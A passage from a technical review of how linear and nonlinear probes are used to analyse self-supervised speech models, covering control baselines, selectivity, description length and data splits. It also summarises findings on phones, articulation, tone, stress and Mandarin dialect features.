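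Comparing single spectral frames with Transformer activations favours the activations, because a spectral frame covers about 25 milliseconds, whereas an activation can draw on the whole recording. The data processing inequality limits an activation to the information in the whole recording, not in one frame, so one frame's activation may well contain more information about a phone than that frame's own audio does. Joining each spectral frame to its neighbours makes the comparison fairer. For example, eleven frames of 40 values make a vector of 440 numbers covering more than a tenth of a second. A model that still does better than this baseline is doing more than collecting nearby evidence. Conditional probing measures what the activations add to the baseline features.

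A strong baseline can account for nearly all of a probe's score. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word. The negative estimates come from probes that had not learned their task perfectly, and they show roughly how large that kind of error can be. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT yielded more information in all eleven languages, but by at most about 12%.

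### The untrained baseline

The untrained baseline, the same network with random weights, often does surprisingly well because random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a random recurrent network and train only a simple readout.

Chrupała and colleagues tested how much this matters for speech. They used three models: a Transformer speech recogniser, a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions to pictures, and a recurrent recogniser built to resemble the second model. They probed a trained and a randomly initialised version of each for phonemes, first from single frames and then from vectors pooled over whole utterances. With the pooled vectors, the probe predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance.

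With single frames, the trained and random versions of the picture-matching network scored almost the same at every layer, and the recurrent recogniser showed a similar pattern. From this test alone, one would conclude that training hardly affects what recurrent networks represent about phonemes. The trained Transformer recogniser scored clearly higher than its random version. Chrupała and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. A random recurrent layer mixes each frame with the ones before it, which gives a linear probe useful local context, and the effect builds up with depth. A random Transformer layer mixes each frame with all the others in the recording, and its probe scores stayed flat across layers.

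With pooled vectors, training made a large difference in all three models. Chrupała and colleagues recommend pooling as a complement to single-frame probes, partly because they want a method to separate trained from random networks. They explain the gap by noting that, in the random recurrent networks, averaging over time brings the vectors close to zero and leaves little to probe. This weakens their argument for pooling, because some of the gap may come from pooling damaging the baseline rather than from anything the trained network learned about phonemes.

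They also point out that earlier phoneme-probing studies, including the one by Belinkov and Glass, had not reported scores for randomly initialised versions of their models. Without scores for an untrained DeepSpeech2, nobody can tell how much of the trained model's lead over the majority answer is due to training.

A trained network can also score below its untrained counterpart. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on single frames to identify 40 speakers. Accuracy was lower in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 than in a randomly initialised network. In the random networks, accuracy rose with depth, perhaps because each layer takes in more context and so averages over more of the utterance. Training had apparently made speakers harder to identify from the later layers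 of wav2vec 2.0, which a comparison with chance alone would not have shown.

The untrained baseline controls for architecture, but it doesn't show what kind of training mattered. A HuBERT trained on non-speech audio is a stricter comparison for claims about speech in particular.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent model of English text, and a standard task in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it kept that tag in every sentence. There is no rule to find, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.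 Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably help.

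Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scored slightly higher because the probe can identify words more easily from it, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, so the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech if judged by accuracy alone, but the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

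Pimentel and colleagues object to the reasoning behind selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. The control task also removes ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one random tag. They also reject the question of whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, because there is no difference in terms of mutual information. This last objection applies only if the goal is to estimate mutual information. A researcher interested in ease of extraction has good reason to care how much of the score comes from the probe's own learning.

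In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2, a text model, with a method that uses no separate classifier. This method places learned vectors in front of the text and has GPT-2 produce the label as its next output. They ran the real and control tasks on both a trained GPT-2 and one with random weights.

| Method | Trained: real / random tags | Random network: real / random tags |
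|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% / 48.8% | 38.8% / 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% / 69.6% | 47.9% / 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% / 74.5% | 13.1% / 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on how easily a method can recognise words in a particular set of activations, as well as on the method's capacity. If it measured only the probe's own ability, it would be the same on both networks, but it was lower on the random network than on the trained one by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the larger probe and 67 for prompting. The two controls also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, yet on the random network it barely beats the majority answer of 12.6%, so by that test it learns the least on its own. Selectivity is therefore a poor measure of the probe alone, although the dependence on activations fits the way Hewitt and Liang used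 control accuracy to compare layers.

### Random labels for speech

The control task requires units that recur, so that a word such as "cat" can appear in both the training and test data. Frames of speech don't recur, since two frames of [b] differ even when the same person says the same word twice. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as the same item before assigning random labels.

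The simplest control is to shuffle the labels across individual frames. A probe can't predict shuffled labels on new recordings, so its held-out score should drop to the majority baseline. If it doesn't, there is an error in the data split or the code. The test is useful for catching such errors but provides little information about the probe's capacity.

Giving each word a random label comes closest to the original design. It requires a time-aligned transcript and enough repetitions of each word. Giving each phone a random label is easier, but English has only about 40 phones, and a linear probe on 768 numbers may learn many arbitrary groupings of them without memorising much. A high control score would then mostly reflect how well the activations separate the phones.

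To build a control for a speaker attribute such as age or accent, a researcher can label each speaker "A" or "B" by coin toss and use that label for everything the speaker says. If the same speakers appear in the training and test sets, a probe can predict these labels by recognising voices. Suppose it identifies the speaker 94.5% of the time, the figure that Shen and colleagues report for wav2vec 2.0, and guesses otherwise. It would be right on 0.945 + 0.055/2, or about 97%, of the frames. An age or accent probe that scored 97% on the same split would therefore not be good evidence that the model encodes anything beyond speaker identity.

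### Description length

A probe that reaches 95% accuracy after 500 examples has found a clearer pattern than one that needs 50,000 to reach the same accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020) build this difference into the score in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to communicate the probe.

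In the simpler of their two versions, the online code, the sender never transmits the probe. Both sides agree in advance on its form, its starting point and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression, both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For n examples with K possible labels, cut at the points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the total length is

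L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Confident predictions add few bits to the sum when they are correct and many when they are wrong.

This example uses 1,000 frames labelled voiced or unvoiced, split into blocks that end at frames 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Each of the first 100 labels takes one bit to encode. The losses below are invented.

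| Block | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: cost | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | 330 | | 430 |

The probes on both layers eventually predict equally well, but the probe on layer B needed more examples, which added 100 bits to its total. Dividing the uncompressed length of 1,000 bits by each total gives compression ratios of 3.0 for layer A and 2.3 for layer B. Ratios are easier to compare across datasets than raw lengths.

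Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The code length was greater for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), as expected. Whether the first or second layer had higher accuracy also depended on the random seed, while their code lengths stayed well apart. On parts of speech, the trained and untrained versions of ELMo's first layer differed by only about two points in accuracy (97.8% and 95.7%), but the untrained version needed about 50% more bits.

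The second version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and removes units that add more to the code length than they save. It gave similar results, and the probes it kept for random tags were several times larger than those for real tags.

These experiments used text, where one word's activation is a reasonably separate example. Speech needs more care because if a researcher shuffles frames before cutting them into blocks, most of the second block will be near-copies of frames in the first, making the code too short. Each block should contain recordings, and preferably speakers, that are absent from earlier blocks. The code length still depends on the probe family and the cutting points, so results from studies that differ in either aren't directly comparable.

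### Varying the probe and its training data

The dispute over probe size matters less if researchers report results for several sizes. When a linear probe and a larger one score alike, as on ELMo's first layer, the attribute is linearly accessible and the larger probe is unnecessary. When the larger probe is clearly better, either the activations encode the attribute nonlinearly or the probe is computing it from something simpler. Running both probes on the spectrogram and on an untrained network helps distinguish these cases. If the larger probe gains just as much there, the gain is little evidence of what the model learned in training.

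Training-set size has a similar effect. Hewitt and Liang cut their 39,832 training sentences to 4,000 and to 400. For parts of speech, selectivity rose while accuracy on the real task stayed high, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise random tags. For grammatical relations, accuracy on the real task fell sharply with the smaller sets. Testing at a single reduced size can therefore give an attribute a low score just because it is harder to learn, so reporting results at several sizes is safer.

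### Keeping training and test data apart

Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if a researcher assigns frames to training and test at random, a probe can score well on a test frame because it was trained on the frame 20 milliseconds earlier. The split therefore has to put all frames from an utterance in the same set. The attribute determines what else the split should keep apart.

For phones, the main question is whether the probe works on new voices. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues compared testing on the training speakers with testing on new ones and found little difference in phone accuracy. This suggests that the probe works on new voices in LibriSpeech, the corpus of audiobook readings they used, but the result may not carry over to corpora with more varied speakers.

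A probe for age, accent or sex must be tested on speakers who were not in its training data, as the coin-toss example shows. This reduces the effective size of the test set, because 20 test speakers provide only 20 independent cases of an attribute that never changes within a speaker, even if they contribute thousands of frames. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is then nearly seven percentage points. Error bars should come from resampling speakers rather than frames.

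A probe for speaker identity has to be tested on the same speakers it was trained on. If each person was recorded in a single session, the probe can identify them by the room and microphone instead of the voice. Where the corpus has more than one session per speaker, the test utterances should come from a session not used in training. Emotion corpora have a similar problem with wording. If a sentence occurs only in the angry recordings, a probe can label it as angry by recognising the sentence, without using the tone of voice.

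Choosing the best layer on the test data can inflate its score considerably. Suppose all 12 layers have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher tests each on 200 recordings. If the sampling errors were independent, the best layer would score about 93.5% on average. The layers share the same recordings, so the real bias is smaller. Choosing a stopping point or a probe size on the test data can also inflate the score. Hewitt and Liang reported accuracy on the data they also used to decide when to stop training, and Voita and Titov switched to a separate test set for this reason. Chrupała and colleagues split their data into only two halves and reported the score from the best training epoch on the second half. They did this for both trained and random networks, so the comparison between them should be less biased than the absolute scores.

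### Testing against many random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar false findings. Its example is a randomly initialised BERT that processed 300 film reviews. At the usual 5% significance threshold, several activation components correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy.

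The correlations are an easier problem than the probe scores. The paper deliberately leaves out the correction for multiple tests and expects that this correction would remove the correlations. Probe scores can be well above chance even after correction, because a random network passes on some information about which words it received. The probe does detect this information, but its success shouldn't be credited to anything the network learned. The right comparison is with probe scores from other random networks.

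The paper proposes a formal test for this. A researcher draws B sets of random weights, probes each network in exactly the same way as the trained one, and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. That is enough networks to test a single claim, but too few for a typical probing study. Testing 21 phonological features at 12 layers takes 252 tests, of which about 13 would pass at the 5% level by chance. A strict Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 252, which would require more than 5,000 random networks. Using only the best layer for each feature, in both the trained and random networks, reduces this to 21 tests and 419 random networks. The size of the difference should be reported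 with the p-value, since a trained network could outscore every random one by only half a point.

Besides random weights, the paper lists comparisons with networks in which only one block has new weights, partly trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. The right comparison depends on the claim. Rotation is a sensible test for a claim about individual units because it mixes them all together. It is useless for testing the accuracy of a linear probe with an ordinary penalty on its weights, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

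### Which control answers which doubt

| Doubt about a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| One answer is very common | majority baseline, balanced accuracy |
| The attribute is easy to read from the audio | the same probe on spectral features, with neighbouring frames |
| Any network of this shape would do as well | untrained networks, preferably many |
| The probe memorised its way to the answer | control task, on trained and untrained networks |
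| The probe needed a great deal of data or capacity | description length, several probe and training-set sizes |
| The probe recognised speakers, sentences or rooms | splits that keep these apart, random labels for speakers |
| The best layer was lucky | separate data for choosing it, correction for multiple tests |
| The model doesn't use the attribute | none of these; the researcher has to change the activations |

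## What probes find about speech sounds and articulation

Most probing studies of speech sounds compare the layers of a trained model. Their most consistent result is that phones are easiest to recover from the middle layers. Researchers have found a similar pattern across layers for articulator positions and tone, but some results for stress and dialects depend heavily on how they labelled the speech.

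### Phones and words in wav2vec 2.0

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, set the pattern for these studies. They preferred not to train classifiers, because a classifier's score depends on how it is built. Their main tool was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how closely two sets of numbers vary together. Suppose each frame has an activation x of 768 numbers and a spectral description y of 80 numbers. CCA looks for weights v and w that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across all frames:

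ρ₁ = max over v and w of corr(v·x, w·y)

It then finds the next best pair of sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has 80 correlations. The similarity score is their average, with a maximum of 1. Pasad and colleagues gave more weight to directions that account for more of the input, which makes the score less sensitive to chance correlations.

If y is a single number, such as pitch, CCA finds only one correlation, and v·x is the prediction of an ordinary linear probe up to scale. CCA thus extends linear probing to targets that are vectors, such as a spectrum or a word embedding.

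Phone labels are categories, so Pasad and colleagues handled them differently. They averaged the frames in the middle third of each phone, where neighbouring sounds have less influence, grouped the averages into 500 clusters and estimated the mutual information between cluster and phone label. They did the same for whole words with 5,000 clusters.

In the 12-layer model, information about phones peaked around layers 6 and 7, and information about word identity followed a similar curve. Similarity to GloVe vectors, which represent word meaning learned from text, peaked at layers 7 and 8. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, phone information peaked twice, at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19. Word identity information was high from layer 12 to layer 18, and similarity to GloVe was highest at layers 14 to 16. Pasad and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy that runs from acoustics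 through phones and words to meaning. The evidence for separate stages is much better in the large model than in the small one, where the peaks nearly coincide.

Activations became less similar to the convolutional encoder's output over the first part of the Transformer, then more similar again in later layers. Pasad and colleagues attribute this later increase to the training task, whose targets come from the encoder. The last two layers often did not follow this pattern. When the researchers hid parts of the input, as in training, and analyzed only the hidden parts, those two layers did follow it and contained more information about phones and words. Probing the last layers on complete recordings therefore tests them under conditions different from training.

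The curves also suggested that the top layers are specialised for the training task, which would make them a poor starting point for speech recognition. Pasad and colleagues tested this by giving those layers new random weights before fine-tuning. This reduced the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of transcribed speech, but by only 0.4 points with ten hours.

### How general the middle-layer peak is

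Later studies varied almost every choice in this design. *Domain-Informed Probing of wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings for Phonetic Features* (Cormac English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen, 2022) averaged all the frames of a phone and trained probes with one hidden layer on TIMIT, a corpus of read American English with hand-marked phones. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) used single frames from the same corpus and also tracked the scores through training. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) took its phone labels from another neural network. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese.

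| Study | Model (12 layers) | Input to the probe or clusters | Source of phone labels | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasad and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | average of a phone's middle third | automatic alignment | 6–7 |
| Cormac English and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | average of a phone | people | about 7 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | single frames | people | 8 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | HuBERT | single frames | people | 9 |
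| Sadok and Alameda-Pineda | HuBERT, WavLM | single frames | another network | 7–8 |
| Sadok and Alameda-Pineda | data2vec | single frames | another network | 4 |
| Gubian and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, four languages | average of a phone | automatic alignment | middle layers |

The peak stays in place when the pooling, label source or language changes, but it moves when the training objective changes. The exception in the table, data2vec, is trained to predict the averaged upper-layer activations of a second copy of itself, so its targets are already the output of many layers.

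A steep decline after the peak seems specific to wav2vec 2.0, though Pasad and colleagues' results might suggest that it is more general. In the models that Tanibata and colleagues trained, the F1 score for phones falls from 0.83 at layer 8 to 0.69 at layer 12 in wav2vec 2.0, but only from about 0.75 to 0.72 in HuBERT. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that the number of dimensions the activations spread over collapses at layer 11 of the small wav2vec 2.0, but not in HuBERT or WavLM. Even in wav2vec 2.0, the information may still be present after the score falls. It may have moved to other frames, or into a form that a small probe can't use, as Choi, Jung and Watanabe found for words.

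For some properties of speech sounds, no layer is clearly best. Tanibata and colleagues also trained probes to find the boundaries between phones to within 20 milliseconds, and the probes scored between about 0.73 and 0.79 at all 12 layers of both models. A boundary usually coincides with an abrupt change in the sound, which is already easy to detect at the first layer.

Cormac English and colleagues examined their probe's errors as well as its scores. To make a [k], a speaker first blocks the airflow, which produces near-silence, and then releases the air. TIMIT labels this closure separately from the release. At the earliest layer, the probe's errors grouped the closures of different consonants together, as one would expect from their sound. By layer 12, the errors grouped each closure with its own release. Since the closure of a [k] sounds much like that of a [t], the later layers must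 be drawing on the surrounding frames.

Their scores for manner and place of articulation are weaker evidence about phonological features. They trained one probe to predict phones, then counted an answer as correct if the predicted phone belonged to the right class. For example, predicting [p] for [b] counted as correct for both place and manner. Their control, which replaced the activations with random numbers, gave less than 2% accuracy per phone. This rules out chance as an explanation but doesn't show how well an untrained network would do. The checkpoint they used had apparently been fine-tuned for transcription, since it came with an output layer for letters, which they removed. Such fine-tuning changes the upper layers most.

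### Broad classes and single phones

*Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* (Ma, Ryant and Liberman, 2020) compared attributes ranging from coarse (speech or silence) to fine (39 separate phones). The probes used only the last layer of each of four models older than wav2vec 2.0. The spectral baseline joined 11 neighbouring frames, so it also had some context. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for this baseline and for DeCoAR, a recurrent model that did best on every task.

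| Attribute | Same answer every time | Spectrum: linear / larger probe | DeCoAR: linear / larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 92.5 | 93.2 / 96.5 | 97.7 / 98.2 |
| Sonorant | 72.1 | 91.9 / 94.3 | 94.4 / 95.2 |
| Vowel | 60.9 | 84.8 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 91.0 |
| Fricative | 28.5 | 59.7 / 75.4 | 77.5 / 82.0 |
| 39 phones | 1.1 | 38.3 / 46.1 | 67.1 / 67.2 |

For sonorants and vowels, probes do little better on DeCoAR than on the spectrum. For fricatives, DeCoAR leads by 18 points with a linear probe but by fewer than 7 with a larger one. This means that much of its advantage comes from making fricatives easier to extract. For single phones, the lead is still 21 points with the larger probe. A study that tested only "vowel" and "sonorant" would have missed most of what DeCoAR adds.

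Ma and colleagues say that all four models outperform the spectral features, but in their figures Mockingjay scores below them on vowels and sonorants with both of these probes. Mockingjay is a Transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a spectrogram. They suspect that its smaller, cleaner training set is the cause. The choice of layer may also be a reason, since later work shows that a Transformer's last layer can perform well below its best one.

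They also trained probes on one version of TIMIT and tested them on others, including copies sent over telephone lines. The phone scores of the spectral features fell by half, and those of DeCoAR fell by 12 to 14%. But a DeCoAR probe trained on clean speech dropped from above 70% to below 30% on copies transmitted from a cellular phone in a moving van.

### From activations to the movements of the mouth

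Phone labels divide speech into segments, but the tongue and lips move continuously. In *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well activations predict those movements. They fitted a separate linear regression for each of the eight speakers in MNGU0 and MOCHA, predicting the 12 sensor channels from each frame's activation h. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured positions on held-out utterances, averaged over channels and speakers.

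The best model, the large WavLM, reached a correlation of r = 0.81, which corresponds to about two thirds of the variance. The small HuBERT reached 0.78. Vertical positions were easier to predict than the horizontal positions of the jaw, the lips and the back of the tongue. Scores also varied between speakers, from 0.73 to 0.87 with the large HuBERT. Cho and colleagues attribute this variation to unstable sensor readings.

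The large HuBERT averaged 0.77 with five minutes of recordings per speaker, 0.79 with ten minutes and 0.80 with everything available. Scores rose steeply up to five minutes and slowly after that. Part of the steep rise probably comes from the regression itself. The smallest amount tested, twenty seconds, gives 1,000 frames, while each channel needs 769 or 1,025 weights, and a regression without a penalty predicts badly when it has about as many weights as frames. With a ridge penalty, even less data might have been enough.

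Across layers, the scores peaked near the middle and again a few layers before the end. Cho and colleagues compare this pattern with earlier results for phonemes. They also found that models with higher articulatory scores tended to do better on SUPERB, a benchmark of speech tasks (rank correlation 0.93). When they fitted a single regression for all speakers, or tested it on a speaker left out of the fitting, the scores fell somewhat but the patterns remained.

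The follow-up, *Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023), extended the test to 62 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian, and to models trained on different languages. Average correlations exceeded 0.8 for every training language, including Korean, French and Dutch, which were not spoken in the recordings. The English models reached 0.835, and a billion-parameter model trained on more than 1,000 languages did no better, at 0.832. Acoustic features reached 0.66.

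The training language made a small difference. For native speakers of English, models trained on English beat models trained on Mandarin by 0.019. For people from Beijing and Shanghai speaking English, the difference was −0.002 and not statistically significant. Cho and colleagues suggest that these speakers keep some of the articulatory habits of Mandarin.

They then tested whether one speaker's regression can stand in for another's. If f_A and f_B are the regressions for speakers A and B, they fitted a further linear map q from the 12 outputs of f_A to the 12 outputs of f_B, using B's recordings, and calculated

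transfer score = corr(q(f_A(h)), f_B(h))

Within groups of speakers of the same language and dialect, the average score was near or above 0.85. Scores were lower between dialects than within them, but crossing from men to women made no significant difference. The weights in q mostly linked each articulator to itself, as one would expect if q were correcting for anatomy and sensor placement.

The transfer score compares one regression's predictions with the other's, so it leaves out the error in f_B. Both regressions use the same activations as input, and the comparison included only the 52 speakers whose own regressions had worked well. A high score is good evidence that the regressions use overlapping parts of the activation space, but it does not measure how accurately A's regression would predict B's sensors.

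Cho and colleagues conclude that the models infer the articulatory movements that caused the sound, but their results support only the weaker claim that activations contain enough information to predict those movements linearly. The lips close for every [p] and the tongue tip rises for every [t], so a model that distinguished only phones and their neighbours would also allow fairly good predictions. Researchers could test between the two explanations by predicting the sensor readings from phone identity and context, then measuring how much the activations improve the prediction. The comparison with acoustic features also gives the activations an advantage, because they include more context, which helps predict slow movements. Neither study includes an untrained network.

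### Tone

The four main tones of Mandarin are level, rising, dipping and falling. In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify these tones in wav2vec 2.0 models from five languages. Certain syllables occur mostly with one tone, so a probe could guess the tone by recognising the consonants and vowels. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues tested the probes only on phoneme sequences that had not appeared in training.

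Tone probes did better on every layer of every speech model than on the F0 curve or MFCCs, and they did worst on a text model. They did best on models trained on Mandarin, Vietnamese or Cantonese, but also did well on those trained on English and French, apart from a sharp drop in the last layers. So a model's activations can contain tone information even if the model wasn't trained on a tone language.

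Shen and colleagues averaged the activations over each syllable, which discards their order. If each activation contained only the pitch at that moment, a rising and a falling syllable with the same average pitch would look alike. The probe's success suggests that individual activations already contain information about the direction of the pitch movement, or about the word.

*A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024) supports the second possibility for part of the effect. It covers wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM and reports similar results for all three. Scores for Mandarin tone and English stress improved with depth, but not because the models tracked F0 better. According to the paper, they probably improved because later layers contain more information about which word is present. The results of Tanibata and colleagues fit this explanation.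 In their wav2vec 2.0, absolute F0 is easiest to predict at layer 1 (R² of 0.92) and harder in the middle layers (0.68 to 0.77), where English stress is easiest to predict.

Gubian and colleagues repeated the tone probes on Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. Tone scores peaked in the middle layers, as phone scores did. They were almost always lower than phone scores, even though the probes had only four to six tones to choose from, compared with about 40 to 50 phones. Models trained on the test language scored higher on both tones and phones, but only from about layers 4 to 6 onward, and usually by a small margin. The margin was largest for Vietnamese, whose model also had the most training data, so the effects of language and amount of data are hard to separate.

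Tone scores depend strongly on which tones the probe has to separate. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) reports linear probes that separated only the dipping and falling tones. On four speakers not in the training data, they reached 82% in the convolutional layers and up to 99% in the higher Transformer layers.

The labels can also disagree with the sound. When two dipping tones meet in Mandarin, speakers pronounce the first as a rising tone, but Shen and colleagues and Gubian and colleagues both label it as dipping, its dictionary form. A probe that followed the pitch perfectly would be marked wrong on these syllables. Recognising the word would give the labelled tone, so layers with more word information have an advantage unrelated to pitch.

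### Stress and position in the word

Stressed syllables tend to be longer, louder and higher in pitch than unstressed ones. *Word stress in self-supervised speech models* (Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz, 2025) probed vowel activations in the 24-layer XLS-R for stress in two-syllable words from five languages. Of the four Transformer layers tested, layer 17 did best in every language. Probes on duration, loudness, pitch and other acoustic measurements of the vowel did much worse. Probes trained on one language lost much of their accuracy on the others.

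Bentum and colleagues took stress labels from a dictionary for Dutch, English and German, and from each language's stress rules for Polish and Hungarian, rather than marking stress by ear. The Polish and Hungarian rules put stress on the first syllable of every two-syllable word. In those two languages, the "stressed" label therefore always falls on the first vowel in the word, and a probe could succeed by detecting word boundaries. Bentum and colleagues acknowledge this.

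The same problem affects the other three languages to a lesser degree. Bentum and colleagues score their probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. If a share p of the words has first-syllable stress, a probe that always calls the first vowel stressed and the second unstressed scores 2p − 1. That gives 0.50 for Dutch, 0.64 for English, 0.68 for German and 1 for Polish and Hungarian. The acoustic measurements came from the vowel alone and contained no direct information about position, so they are a poor baseline. Testing only Dutch, English and German words, with equal numbers stressed on each syllable, would remove the advantage of knowing a vowel's position.

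### Mandarin sub-dialects and automatic labels

Labels from a speech recogniser, unlike dictionary labels, may vary with the speaker's accent, which matters for Shang and colleagues' study of Mandarin sub-dialects. They took about three hours of speech from KeSpeech, a corpus covering eight regional varieties of Mandarin. They balanced the number of speakers and kept training and test speakers apart. They used Allosaurus and PanPhon to label 22 features. The speech model was a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 trained on Mandarin videos and podcasts, and they fitted a linear probe to single frames for each feature and layer.

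At layer 7, which they chose because the pattern was clearest there, Beijing speech scored far higher than the other varieties on half of the features and about the same on the rest. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Feature | Beijing | Average of the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| velaric (clicks) | 0.833 | 0.541 | 0.292 |
| syllabic | 0.825 | 0.616 | 0.209 |
| coronal | 0.798 | 0.595 | 0.203 |
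| nasal | 0.782 | 0.582 | 0.200 |
| sonorant | 0.816 | 0.626 | 0.190 |
| voice | 0.748 | 0.611 | 0.137 |
| high | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.021 |
| labial | 0.653 | 0.641 | 0.012 |
| strident | 0.664 | 0.659 | 0.005 |
| round | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.003 |

Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to acoustics. They argue that the model represents salient features such as "labial" and "strident" equally well in all varieties. How well it represents subtler features such as "nasal" and "back" depends more on how closely the speech resembles the training data, which favours the Beijing variety.

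The click feature is a serious problem for this explanation. It has the largest difference of any feature, even though Mandarin has no clicks. Shang and colleagues leave it out of their analysis for that reason, but it is a useful test of the labels because any frame labelled as a click must be an error. If the probe is almost always right about the frames not labelled as clicks, a macro-F1 of 0.833 implies an F1 of about 0.67 for the supposed clicks in Beijing speech, compared with 0.08 for the other varieties. The probe would then be reproducing the recogniser's mistakes much better for Beijing than for the others. There may be very few such frames, which would make the figure unreliable, but it shows that a large difference can arise without any difference in how the model represents Mandarin sounds.

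"Syllabic" and "sonorant" don't fit the acoustic explanation either. They separate broad classes, such as vowels from consonants, and Ma and colleagues found such classes easy to detect even from a spectrum. A score near 0.62 for "syllabic" is surprisingly low for a model trained on Mandarin, and poor labels or timing would be an obvious cause. Shang and colleagues call "labial" and "round" stable, but the probes don't recover them especially well, with scores below 0.66 everywhere. Beijing's scores for "nasal" also rise and fall from layer to layer, which looks more like an unstable measurement than a property of the model. If the three hours of data were divided evenly, each variety would have about 22 minutes for training and testing combined.

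One result supports the labels. Jiang-Huai Mandarin, spoken around the lower Yangtze, keeps an old class of short syllables that end in a glottal stop, and it has the highest score for "constricted glottis", the feature that marks this sound. The recogniser must therefore have picked up some real differences between the varieties. But it could still make many more errors on some varieties than on others, and such errors could produce the Beijing pattern.

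## What probes find about speaker, prosody, emotion and voice quality

A phone lasts a fraction of a second, but a speaker's identity, usual pitch and mood tend to last for a whole recording. Researchers therefore often use pooled activations to probe for these attributes. Probes recover gender and pitch easily from almost every speech model. Results for energy, emotion and voice quality vary much more, often because the recordings and labels differ.

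### Eleven models and six attributes

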